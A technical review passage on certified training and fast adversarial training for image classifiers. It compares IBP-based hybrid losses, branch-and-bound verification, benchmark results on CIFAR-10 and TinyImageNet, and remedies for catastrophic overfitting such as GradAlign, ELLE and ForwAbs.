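Early results on CIFAR-10 were modest. Shi and colleagues' version of IBP reached 66.8% clean and 52.9% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 48.9% and 35.0% at 8/255. CROWN-IBP, from 2019, reached 71.5% and 54.0% at 2/255. At 8/255, a later, faster version reached 46.3% and 33.4%, slightly worse than IBP despite its tighter bound. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, Gowal and colleagues certified only 6.1% of test images at 1/255, compared with the 0.1% accuracy expected from guessing.

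### Mixing an attack with a bound

An IBP loss overestimates the worst loss and an attack underestimates it, so most later methods combine the two.

SABR, from Müller and colleagues, applies IBP to a small part of the allowed set. It first runs a PGD attack, then draws a box of half-width λε around the point it finds, moving the box inwards if it would extend beyond the budget. It then computes the loss from IBP bounds over this box. For Network B at ε = 0.3, the true worst loss is 0.201. The SABR loss with λ = 0.1 is 0.224, much closer than the full IBP loss of 0.554.

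TAPS instead divides the network into two parts. IBP passes intervals through the first part, and PGD then searches the resulting box of intermediate values for those that produce the worst outputs from the second. IBP overestimates the worst-case loss and PGD underestimates it, so their errors partly cancel. TAPS is slow because it runs a separate attack for each class. A variant, STAPS, applies TAPS within SABR's small box.

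De Palma and colleagues showed that much simpler combinations work as well. Their MTL-IBP loss is a weighted average:

$$L_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\, L(x_{\text{adv}}) + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}(x)$$

Here $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the image the attack found. Setting the coefficient α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives IBP training. The paper calls a family of losses "expressive" if it rises continuously from the adversarial loss to the IBP loss as α increases. SABR also meets this definition, with λ as its coefficient. CC-IBP averages the true class's leads before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP averages the logarithms of the two losses. On Network B with α = 0.1, the losses are 0.237 for MTL-IBP, 0.224 for CC-IBP and 0.223 for Exp-IBP.

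Clean accuracy falls steadily as α rises. Certified accuracy often rises at first and then falls, because a verifier can prove very little about a network trained with too small an α, and too large an α constrains the network as heavily as IBP does. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.004 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255. The IBP loss is so large at the first setting that it influences the weights more than its 0.4% weighting suggests.

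The attack matters more at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at 8/255. Replacing the attacked image with the clean one in CC-IBP lowered certified accuracy from 63.8% to 38.8% at 2/255, even with α raised to compensate. At 8/255, the same change lowered it only from 35.3% to 33.2% and raised clean accuracy by four points. The attack does not have to be strong. At 2/255, a single-step attack gave 62.9% certified accuracy and reduced training time from 4.9 hours to 3.0.

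A hybrid loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst loss. In Network A at a budget of 0.23, for example, PGD usually misses the adversarial example because it starts where the ReLU is off. The attack loss is then 0.313, and MTL-IBP with α = 0.01 gives 0.317, less than half the true worst loss of 0.713. A low training loss therefore does not prove that these networks are robust, so they need a separate certificate after training.

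As with the tightness paradox in pure certified training, the hybrid that estimated the worst loss most accurately was not the best training objective. De Palma and colleagues ran a slow verifier on 100 held-out CIFAR-10 images to get a much closer estimate of the worst loss. The settings with the best balance of clean and verified loss overestimated the worst loss at 2/255 and underestimated it at 8/255.

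### The final certificate: branch and bound

After training, a verifier tries to certify each test image, starting with IBP and CROWN because they are fastest. If neither proves the prediction safe, the verifier turns to branch and bound, which picks an unstable ReLU and bounds the margin once with that unit on and once with it off. The unit is exactly linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter.

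One split is enough to certify Network B's prediction at ε = 1.5, where CROWN alone fails because its lower bound on the margin is −0.5. The verifier can split on the subtracted unit, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1). If that unit is off, the margin is 0.5 plus the output of the other ReLU, so it is at least 0.5. If it is on, the other unit is also on and the margin is exactly 1.5. The margin is positive in both cases, so the prediction is safe. The same argument works for any ε.

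Real networks need many more splits. With k unstable units there are up to 2^k cases, although a good verifier settles most of them in groups. The procedure ends when the verifier has proved every case, when an attack finds a counterexample, or when time runs out. Mao and colleagues allowed 1,000 seconds per image, and De Palma and colleagues allowed 1,800. If time runs out, the image counts as uncertified, even if no adversarial example exists.

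The newer training methods depend heavily on this step at 2/255. Mao and colleagues certified the same CIFAR-10 networks with three verifiers:

| Training method | Certified by IBP, % | Certified by CROWN-IBP, % | Certified by branch and bound, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| SABR | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
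| MTL-IBP | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

Someone who used only the fast verifiers would rank plain IBP and CROWN-IBP as the best training methods and MTL-IBP as the worst. The choice of verifier matters far less at a perturbation budget of 8/255, where De Palma and colleagues certified 34.6% of images for their MTL-IBP network with IBP alone and 35.4% with branch and bound.

Verification can also take longer than training. In CTBench, training the MTL-IBP network for 2/255 took 10 hours and certifying it took 75. The results do not seem to depend much on which branch-and-bound program is used. When Mao and colleagues compared two such programs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the two gave different results on 15 images at 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

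Adversarially trained networks are much harder to certify. Mao and colleagues list the certified accuracy of these networks as approximately zero because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within the time limit. Ten images is a small sample, but MTL-IBP reaches 64%, so a larger sample would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

### Accuracy and training time in CTBench

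CTBench trained every method on the same seven-layer convolutional ReLU network and tuned each one separately. The accuracy columns below give clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255, % | CIFAR-10, 8/255, % | TinyImageNet, 1/255, % | Training hours, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 / about 0 | 78.71 / about 0 | 46.78 / about 0 | 7.8, 17.8, 27.8 |
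| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 3.3, 3.1, 18.6 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 7.5, 5.8, 55.6 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 6.7, 11.4, 30.6 |
| TAPS | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 28.64 / 21.58 | 30.6, 9.2, 77.8 |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21 | 51.49 / 35.11 | 30.63 / 22.31 | 12.5, 27.5, 91.7 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 10.0, 6.1, 41.7 |

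With ordinary training, the same network has 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, certified training therefore lowers clean accuracy by at least 37 points, while adversarial training lowers it by about 13.

Many of the differences between certified methods are too small to mean much. Over three training runs at 8/255, every certified method except CROWN-IBP had an average certified accuracy between 34.9% and 35.3%, with standard deviations of up to 0.6 points. At 2/255, SABR, STAPS and MTL-IBP averaged 63.6%, 64.0% and 64.0% certified accuracy. These three have a real lead over plain IBP, of about eight points in certified accuracy and ten in clean accuracy.

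The training times were measured on two kinds of graphics card, so they are comparable only within a dataset and budget. IBP took less time than adversarial training in all three settings, partly because Mao and colleagues used an attack that requires a lot of computation, with three restarts of eight or ten steps each on CIFAR-10. By their count, an IBP step takes only about twice the computation of an ordinary training step. The main drawbacks of certified bounds are therefore lower clean accuracy and the computation needed for verification, at least when IBP supplies the bound.

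Two papers from 2026 add an adversarially trained teacher to a hybrid loss. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains a network with CC-IBP while pulling its last hidden layer towards the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains the network to give the same class probabilities on attacked images as the teacher gives on clean ones, and adds an IBP loss. Melis and colleagues report 79.2% clean and 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255, compared with 81.6% and 64.6% for CC-Dist. At 8/255 they report 53.7% clean and 35.8% certified accuracy, so a teacher has not raised certified accuracy much at the larger budget.

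SortNet, whose architecture is robust by design, reached 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255, according to De Palma and colleagues. Its certified accuracy was about five percentage points higher than MTL-IBP's, with no loss of clean accuracy. At 2/255, SortNet reached only 67.7% clean and 56.9% certified accuracy, so its advantage does not hold at the smaller budget.

### The case against single-point comparisons

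De Palma and colleagues reported 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy for MTL-IBP at 2/255. For the same method, CTBench reported lower clean accuracy (78.82%) but higher certified accuracy (64.41%). CTBench chose settings for certified accuracy alone, while the earlier paper also considered clean accuracy, which explains most of the difference.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that the usual comparisons are unreliable because every method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. A paper that reports only one setting can make its method look better or worse depending on which it chooses. They propose comparing each method's Pareto front instead, which is the set of results where no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other.

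To find these fronts, Kaulen and colleagues ran an automated search over each method's settings, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the training budget and the weight on each loss. Each search tried 300 combinations, in three runs of 100. Branch and bound would have taken too long to run on every trial, so they used certified accuracy under faster verifiers to guide the search and ran branch and bound only on the most promising networks. The table shows one result from each front, which Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison with CTBench, again with clean accuracy first.

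| Training method, retuned | CIFAR-10, 2/255, % | CIFAR-10, 8/255, % | TinyImageNet, 1/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The largest changes are for CROWN-IBP at 2/255, which gains 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 of certified accuracy over CTBench, and for SABR on TinyImageNet, which gains 11.5 and 6.5. In CTBench, SABR looked much worse than MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet and certified fewer images than CROWN-IBP. On the new fronts, SABR is the better choice for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. Part of CROWN-IBP's gain probably does not come from tuning, because Kaulen and colleagues turned off a shortcut on CIFAR-10 that saves computation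 but gave worse results.

At 8/255, the fronts are close together, and all four methods contribute to the combined front. One IBP network has 62.2% clean and 28.3% certified accuracy, while the SABR network with the highest clean accuracy has 59.1% and 28.7%. Where certified accuracy is higher, MTL-IBP reaches 51.9% and 35.7%, slightly ahead of IBP's 51.0% and 35.4%. The choice of method should therefore depend on how much clean accuracy one can give up for certified accuracy.

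The search also suggests that dropping the clean loss was a mistake. Kaulen and colleagues found that the weight κ on the clean loss was among the most important settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP. Three IBP networks at 2/255 seem to have ended the ramp-up with κ at about 0.89, 0.51 and 0.18, if the listed end values are fractions of the starting values, as the search defined them. As κ fell, certified accuracy rose only from 54.3% to 55.5% to 56.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 75.3% to 71.4% to 69.2%.

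The search behind the new fronts trained each setting only once, so a setting can appear on a front because of a lucky run. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three random seeds, some were worse than others on both measures. They treat differences under half a point as insignificant, and by that threshold MTL-IBP has no significant gain in certified accuracy over CTBench at 2/255. The fast verifiers also may not rank the hybrids reliably. Among the ten MTL-IBP networks on the 2/255 front, the rank correlation between certified accuracy under CROWN and under branch and bound was only 0.33. The search may therefore have discarded networks that would have had high certified accuracy under branch and bound.

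A more serious problem is that most researchers in this area, including Kaulen and colleagues and De Palma and colleagues, chose settings by their accuracy on the test images, which inflates the final figures. Kaulen and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every resulting front was worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at 8/255 most were. They conclude, probably rightly, that earlier papers substantially overestimated performance. But if the final networks never trained on the images set aside, having less training data would explain some of the drop.

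Comparing whole fronts also multiplies verification time. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the search for MTL-IBP settings took 237 hours, and running branch and bound on ten selected networks took about 1,300 hours. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced verification time to 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged. Kaulen and colleagues call this a more than tenfold saving, but their figures give about sixfold. They recommend designing training methods for fast verification instead of relying on longer time limits. This seems sensible for anyone who wants to use certificates in practice, though by that standard the hybrids' lead at 2/255 would shrink or disappear unless their settings changed.

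### Are Jacobian-penalised networks certifiable?

None of the Jacobian-penalty experiments discussed so far reports certified accuracy on these benchmarks, and neither CTBench nor Kaulen and colleagues included such a penalty. The closest figure is the average certified radius of about 1.2/255 for Hosseini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks. But an average radius does not show how many images are certified at 2/255, and branch and bound might have certified larger radii.

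A related method, introduced in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), gives some idea of what to expect. It combines adversarial training with a penalty on the looseness of the verifier's relaxation. At 2/255, a later run on a wider network reached 80.5% clean and 62.0% certified accuracy, close to the best hybrids. At 8/255, it certified only 27.6%, compared with 35.0% for plain IBP. A Jacobian penalty is even less directly connected to the bounds, since it controls the slope at the original image and does not directly reduce the number of unstable ReLUs. It could tighten the bounds indirectly by making the network more nearly linear, as multi-step adversarial training appears to do. But CTBench's adversarially trained networks remained uncertifiable in practice, so near-linearity alone may not be enough.

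Testing this properly would be difficult because a Jacobian penalty probably works best with smooth activations. The standard benchmarks use ReLU networks, and their verifiers split each unstable ReLU into two linear pieces. Smooth activations such as GELUs have no linear pieces, so verifying a network that uses them would require a different way of splitting. Training with ReLUs would avoid this problem but might make the penalty less effective.

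## Certified bounds and cheaper penalties tested under the same attacks

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma et al.) tests the common assumption that certified training makes a network easier to verify but less accurate under real attacks. The study tunes certified losses for accuracy under AutoAttack instead of certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets, these losses matched or beat adversarial training with five PGD steps, but clean accuracy fell sharply. On CIFAR-100, multi-step adversarial training was still more robust. The study does not test a Jacobian penalty, although one of its methods, ForwAbs, is closely related to one.

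### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM examples takes about a third of the computation of five-step PGD training, but the network can suddenly lose its robustness to PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a run in which this happened to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%, so testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the network had improved.

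FGSM finds the worst allowed change if the gradient of the loss is the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this by taking the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. This cosine, called gradient alignment, is 1 for a linear function and 0 when the two gradients are perpendicular. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. The direction of the FGSM step was then nearly useless, so the network was training on images that were hardly adversarial.

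They found the cause in a much smaller network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Its ReLUs were mostly off on clean images, but a little random noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. The filter behaves like the single unit in Network A, which is off at the image but turns on a short distance away. But in deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

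Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found with a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but is not necessary. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied why training does not recover. Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while accuracy under ten-step PGD lost 69–77% of its value, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow back to the robust weights. The collapse took about 75 batches, but the FGSM and PGD directions had been drifting apart for 200–300 batches before it.

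*SORA* (2026) groups the remedies into random noise, penalties and adaptive step sizes. Noise takes the least computation. Starting FGSM from a random point within the budget works on CIFAR-10 up to 9/255, but at 10/255 Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 0% accuracy under PGD. They argue that the random start helps only because it shortens the average step. Plain FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as the random start (45.4% under PGD, compared with 45.6%). N-FGSM, the version De Palma and colleagues mostly used, draws noise from a range twice as wide as the budget, adds a full FGSM step, and does not move the result back inside the budget, but it also collapses at larger budgets.

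### GradAlign and ELLE: penalties on how the gradient changes

GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds the misalignment to the FGSM training loss:

$$\Omega = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\,1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)\right]$$

Here η is random noise within the budget. The cosine depends only on the directions of the two gradients, not their lengths, which is the main difference from a Jacobian penalty. For example, suppose a network has two inputs and the margin 1 − 50(x₁ + x₂). At the origin, raising both inputs by a little more than 0.01 flips the prediction. The Jacobian penalty is large, as it should be, but the GradAlign penalty is zero because the gradient points the same way everywhere. GradAlign alone would therefore not make this network more robust. It is meant to keep FGSM accurate, and the robustness has to come from training on the FGSM examples.

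ELLE, a later penalty, avoids gradients altogether. It picks two random points within the budget and a third point on the line between them. If the loss were linear, its value at the third point would be a weighted average of the other two, and ELLE penalises the difference. In Network A at a budget of 0.23, every Jacobian penalty at the original input is zero. The ELLE penalty is positive for about 29% of random pairs, because at least one of the two points lies where the ReLU is on. (GradAlign has trouble here, since the cosine is undefined when one gradient is zero.)

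In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, training with GradAlign took about three times as long as training with FGSM, because GradAlign uses double backpropagation. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, GradAlign reached 47.6% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts, compared with 45.1% for FGSM with a random start and 50.0% for ten-step PGD training. Under AutoAttack, GradAlign reached 44.5% and FGSM with a random start reached 42.8%. GradAlign's gain over FGSM was much larger at 16/255, where it reached 28.9% under PGD and FGSM had 0% with or without a random start. Two-step PGD training averaged 9.9% at that radius, and ten-step PGD training reached 33.2%.

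GradAlign makes little difference when FGSM training doesn't collapse. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 trained with FGSM had 30.6% accuracy under PGD without GradAlign and 30.5% with it. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' Swin network did collapse under FGSM training at the same perturbation budget, so collapse also depends on the network and the training schedule.

### ForwAbs: the growth of interval bounds in one evaluation

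De Palma and colleagues had reason to expect that interval bounds could serve the same purpose as a local-linearity penalty. Networks trained with more attack steps have lower IBP losses. They also found that the IBP loss rises with the budget under N-FGSM training, which is prone to collapse, but falls under five-step and ten-step PGD training. They asked whether lowering the bounds directly would prevent the collapse.

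ForwAbs does this with very little computation. For a network with weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_n$, the objective is

$$L(x_{\text{adv}}) + \lambda\, \mathbf{1}^\top \bar{\delta}^{\,n}, \qquad \bar{\delta}^{\,1} = 2\varepsilon |W_1| \mathbf{1}, \qquad \bar{\delta}^{\,k} = |W_k|\, \bar{\delta}^{\,k-1}$$

where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked image and **1** is a vector of ones. The last formula is IBP's rule for the width of an interval after a linear layer. A ReLU can narrow an interval but never widen it. Skipping every ReLU therefore gives an upper limit on the width of each output interval, and $\bar{\delta}^{\,n}$ is that limit. IBP needs two evaluations because the effect of a ReLU depends on where the interval lies, so it has to track the centres too. ForwAbs needs only the widths, which take one evaluation of a network with absolute weights and no biases or ReLUs.

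The limit is exact when every unit is active. At ε = 0.3, IBP and ForwAbs both give Network B's margin an interval of width 2.4, although the true width is 0. For Network A, the true width is 1.6. IBP gives 1.6 because the ReLU cuts off part of the interval, while ForwAbs gives 4.8. ForwAbs therefore misses cancellation, as IBP does, and can also be looser than IBP. It does not bound the loss either, since a narrow interval can still lie on the wrong side of zero.

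ForwAbs also barely depends on the image, because pixel values enter only through batch normalisation. It is in effect a penalty on the weights, but it does more than shrink them. In De Palma and colleagues' test, a strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights did not lower the IBP loss to a similar level.

The other certified loss in most of their tests is Exp-IBP, one of the expressive losses introduced earlier. It multiplies powers of the attack loss and the IBP loss:

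$$L(x_{\text{adv}})^{1-\alpha}\; L_{\text{IBP}}(x)^{\alpha}$$

Exp-IBP works better with deep networks, where the IBP loss can start at around 10¹⁶. If the attack loss is 2 and α = 0.02, Exp-IBP gives 4.1 when the IBP loss is 10¹⁶ and 2.2 when it has fallen to 100. MTL-IBP, the weighted average, needs a tiny α to get through the start of training. With α = 10⁻⁸, its IBP term starts at 10⁸, which is far larger than the attack loss, but drops to 0.000001 once the IBP loss falls to 100, which is too small to have any effect. De Palma and colleagues used these values of α for their 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

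### Short training runs

The main tests trained a PreActResNet-18 on a 30-epoch schedule that is common in work on one-step training (15 epochs on SVHN). With plain FGSM at 24/255, the network lost its robustness to multi-step attacks by epoch 3. Exp-IBP, MTL-IBP and ForwAbs all prevented this loss at both 24/255 and 8/255. De Palma and colleagues chose the settings for this experiment on the test images, so it shows only that suitable settings exist.

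They then switched to N-FGSM and tuned each method for AutoAttack accuracy on held-out images. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 24/255, averaged over five runs, for the PreActResNet-18 and two shallower convolutional networks. The last row gives the IBP loss before training.

| AutoAttack accuracy at 24/255, % | PreActResNet-18 | 7 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 13.67 | 14.50 | 15.26 |
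| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 12.92 | 14.98 | 14.36 |
| Five-step PGD | 12.39 | 13.29 | 12.94 |
| Ten-step PGD | 15.83 | 16.03 | 15.28 |
| *IBP loss before training* | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 × 10⁵ | 1 × 10⁴ |

Both certified methods beat five-step PGD on all three networks, though on the PreActResNet-18 the gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. Exp-IBP improves steadily as the network gets shallower, and it matches ten-step PGD on the five-layer network. It also considerably outperforms N-FGSM there, even though N-FGSM did not collapse, so preventing collapse is not its only benefit. De Palma and colleagues attribute the effect of depth to the bounds, which start out enormous in a deep network, so that reducing them does more harm to other aspects of performance.

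On one graphics card, ForwAbs took barely longer per epoch than N-FGSM alone. Exp-IBP took slightly less time than five-step PGD, and ten-step PGD took almost twice as long as five-step PGD. ELLE-A, the version of ELLE tested, was slightly faster than Exp-IBP and much slower than ForwAbs, but its speed depends heavily on the card.

These gains do not extend to every budget or dataset. On CIFAR-10, the certified methods matched or beat ELLE-A from 20/255 upwards. With the settings tuned for 24/255, however, they lost a lot of robustness at 12/255, though separate tuning could reduce the loss. On CIFAR-100, they prevented the collapse but lowered average robustness at every budget below 24/255, and ELLE-A beat them at every budget. On SVHN, N-FGSM never collapsed. ForwAbs added a little robustness there, but MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255.

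An alternative is to stop N-FGSM before it collapses, which De Palma and colleagues did by keeping the weights with the best PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, early-stopped N-FGSM reached 12.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 15.4% for Exp-IBP and 15.0% for ForwAbs. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, it reached 4.3%, slightly ahead of both.

### Longer training, and pure IBP against ten-step PGD

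De Palma and colleagues repeated the comparison with a schedule typical of certified training, running the seven-layer network for 160 epochs. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255, % | CIFAR-10, 16/255, % | CIFAR-10, 24/255, % | CIFAR-100, 24/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 77.28 / 37.76 | 62.38 / 7.13 | 57.46 / 0.23 | 29.07 / 0.02 |
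| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 74.26 / 37.92 | 46.54 / 17.61 | 30.15 / 14.39 | 16.85 / 4.31 |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 76.30 / 38.44 | 31.30 / 20.72 | 23.03 / 14.79 | 6.85 / 3.25 |
| IBP alone | 39.37 / 29.43 | 31.65 / 21.72 | 23.51 / 16.73 | 7.29 / 3.78 |
| Five-step PGD | 79.81 / 37.32 | 64.07 / 18.19 | 49.31 / 11.47 | 28.53 / 5.52 |
| Ten-step PGD | 77.07 / 40.14 | 58.44 / 21.13 | 39.99 / 15.14 | 23.56 / 6.15 |

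IBP alone, which runs no attacks during training, has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of these six methods on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 24/255. Its lead over ten-step PGD is within the margin of error at 16/255, but its 1.6-point lead at 24/255 is not. At 24/255, IBP's true robust accuracy lies between 16.56%, the share of test images it certifies, and 16.73%, its AutoAttack accuracy. The 15.14% for ten-step PGD is only an upper limit, which a stronger attack might lower.

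At 24/255 the IBP network classifies 23.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 40.0% for ten-step PGD and 10% for guessing. Few people would accept losing 16.5 points of clean accuracy to gain 1.6 points under attack. De Palma and colleagues tuned only for AutoAttack accuracy and point out that other criteria would give better compromises. On the PreActResNet-18 at 20/255, for example, a light penalty reduced the collapse with little loss of clean accuracy.

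At 8/255, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, certified training makes little difference. Exp-IBP beats five-step PGD by 1.1 points, but N-FGSM alone beats five-step PGD by 0.4, and ten-step PGD is the most robust. On CIFAR-100, every certified method is less robust than both versions of PGD training. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the larger number of classes makes tight bounds harder to achieve.

Earlier signs that certified training could beat adversarial training in accuracy under attack at 8/255 were partly due to weak baselines. In CTBench, SABR and MTL-IBP had 36.1% and 36.0% accuracy under attack, just above the 35.9% for ten-step PGD training. In De Palma and colleagues' table, N-FGSM reached 37.8% on the same kind of network with far less computation. They also attacked the published networks from the expressive-losses paper, which were tuned for certified accuracy. At 2/255, the best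 of these had 69.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, while training on a one-step attack alone gave 74.5%.

### GradAlign, ELLE and N-FGSM under one protocol

De Palma and colleagues did not run GradAlign. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained it alongside about twenty other methods, each for 100 epochs on a ResNet-18 with three random seeds. They kept the weights with the best PGD accuracy on held-out images, which rescues methods that collapse late. These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255:

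| Training method | Clean, % | AutoAttack, % | Training time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17 | 37.28 | 1,996 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59 | 47.77 | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 79.39 | 47.99 | 5,612 |
| ELLE | 77.78 | 32.46 | 2,943 |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.36 | 50.49 | 7,027 |

GradAlign took nearly three times as long as N-FGSM and gained 0.2 points. On TinyImageNet it took longer than multi-step PGD and was less robust (17.9% compared with 19.8%). A local-linearity penalty is therefore hard to justify at budgets where noise alone prevents the collapse.

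ELLE's average includes a failed run. The standard deviation over the three runs is 25 points, which fits two runs at about 47% and one at about 3%. By the same reasoning, the failed run still had about 37% accuracy under 50-step PGD. A gap that wide suggests gradient masking, even though ELLE's penalty is meant to keep the loss linear. De Palma and colleagues saw no collapse with ELLE-A, but they used shorter training and a different underlying attack.

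Other recent remedies for catastrophic overfitting don't need a local-linearity penalty. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes the problem to gradients concentrated in a few pixels and adapts the norm of the attack to those gradients, using 1.02 times as much compute as FGSM training. With a noisy start and an added consistency term, the method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

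### What this implies for Jacobian penalties

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested a Jacobian penalty and a certified bound under the same attacks. Tsyganov and colleagues compared their penalty with other Jacobian norms, and Pan and Yao's benchmark includes neither a certified loss nor a standard Jacobian penalty.

ForwAbs is the nearest thing to a Jacobian penalty in De Palma and colleagues' comparison. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian is a product of the weight matrices with the rows of inactive units set to zero. No entry can exceed the corresponding entry of $|W_n| \cdots |W_1|$ in size. Summing the entries gives

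$$\mathbf{1}^\top \bar{\delta}^{\,n} \;\ge\; 2\varepsilon\, \|J(x')\|_{1,1} \quad \text{for every input } x'$$

where the norm on the right is the one in Wu and Li's bound for ℓ∞ attacks. ForwAbs therefore limits the Jacobian everywhere, very loosely, while a Jacobian penalty limits it tightly but only at the training images.

That difference matters for catastrophic overfitting. The noise-amplifying filter in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network was mostly off on clean images, so it added little to the Jacobian there. A Jacobian penalty on clean images would hardly have restrained it, whereas ForwAbs counts the filter's weights whether it is on or off. Computing the Jacobian at noisy images would include the filter's effect and might work better. Unlike a Jacobian penalty, however, ForwAbs also penalises paths that cancel, as in Network B, which may partly explain its low clean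 accuracy at large budgets.

Pan's training method provides some more direct evidence. One loss term is the squared distance between the clean and attacked images' logits. For a small change δ, this is roughly $\|J\delta\|_2^2$, which penalizes the Jacobian only in the attack direction. With this term alone, training was stable but the network was less robust than those trained with the best one-step methods. Adding a second penalty, on the pattern of logit changes across the batch, made the network more robust, but half of the CIFAR-10 runs then collapsed. Pan fixed this by resetting the weights to their running average whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images dropped. The full method reached 50.5% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, matching multi-step PGD in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, it slightly outperformed multi-step PGD with roughly half the computation.

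A fair test of the full Jacobian penalty would need a smooth network, because the input-gradient penalty did so badly with ReLUs on ImageNet. De Palma and colleagues have already built a suitable one by replacing the ReLUs in their PreActResNet-18 with softplus units. FGSM training still collapsed at 24/255 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while Exp-IBP, MTL-IBP and ForwAbs each prevented the collapse. Adding Hoffman and colleagues' random-projection penalty to that experiment would take little extra work.

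## Whether the gains hold against other attacks, norms and corruptions

A network that withstands PGD at 8/255 may still fail against a stronger attack with the same norm and budget. It may also fail against an attack with a larger budget or a different norm. It may even fail under changes not tailored to the image, such as noise, blur, or one fixed pattern added to every photograph. A certificate rules out the first kind of failure by proof but guarantees much less about the other two. A Jacobian penalty guarantees nothing about any of the three, so the evidence for it has to come from tests.

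### Stronger attacks within the same budget

Zhang and colleagues proved that one of their CROWN-IBP networks classifies at least 93.32% of MNIST test images correctly under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3. Under their own attack, its accuracy was 96.38%. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on it, accuracy fell to 93.96%, almost entirely because of the gradient-free Square Attack. The original attack was therefore too weak, but the proof guarantees that no attack within the 0.3 limit can lower accuracy by more than another 0.64 points.

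Without a certificate, high accuracy under attack may be due to gradient masking. Network A is the simplest case, because its gradient is zero at the original input even though an adversarial example lies 0.225 away. Researchers have several checks for masking, and most of them detect it in Network A at a budget of 0.23.

A gradient-free attack on Network A would succeed quickly, since only four possible changes move both inputs by the full budget, and one of them, raising both, flips the prediction. A transfer attack computes its changes on a different network and applies them to the target. The softplus version of Network A has a small but nonzero gradient, so one FGSM step on it raises both inputs to 0.63, which also fools the original. If either kind of attack does better than a direct gradient attack, the target's gradients are misleading.

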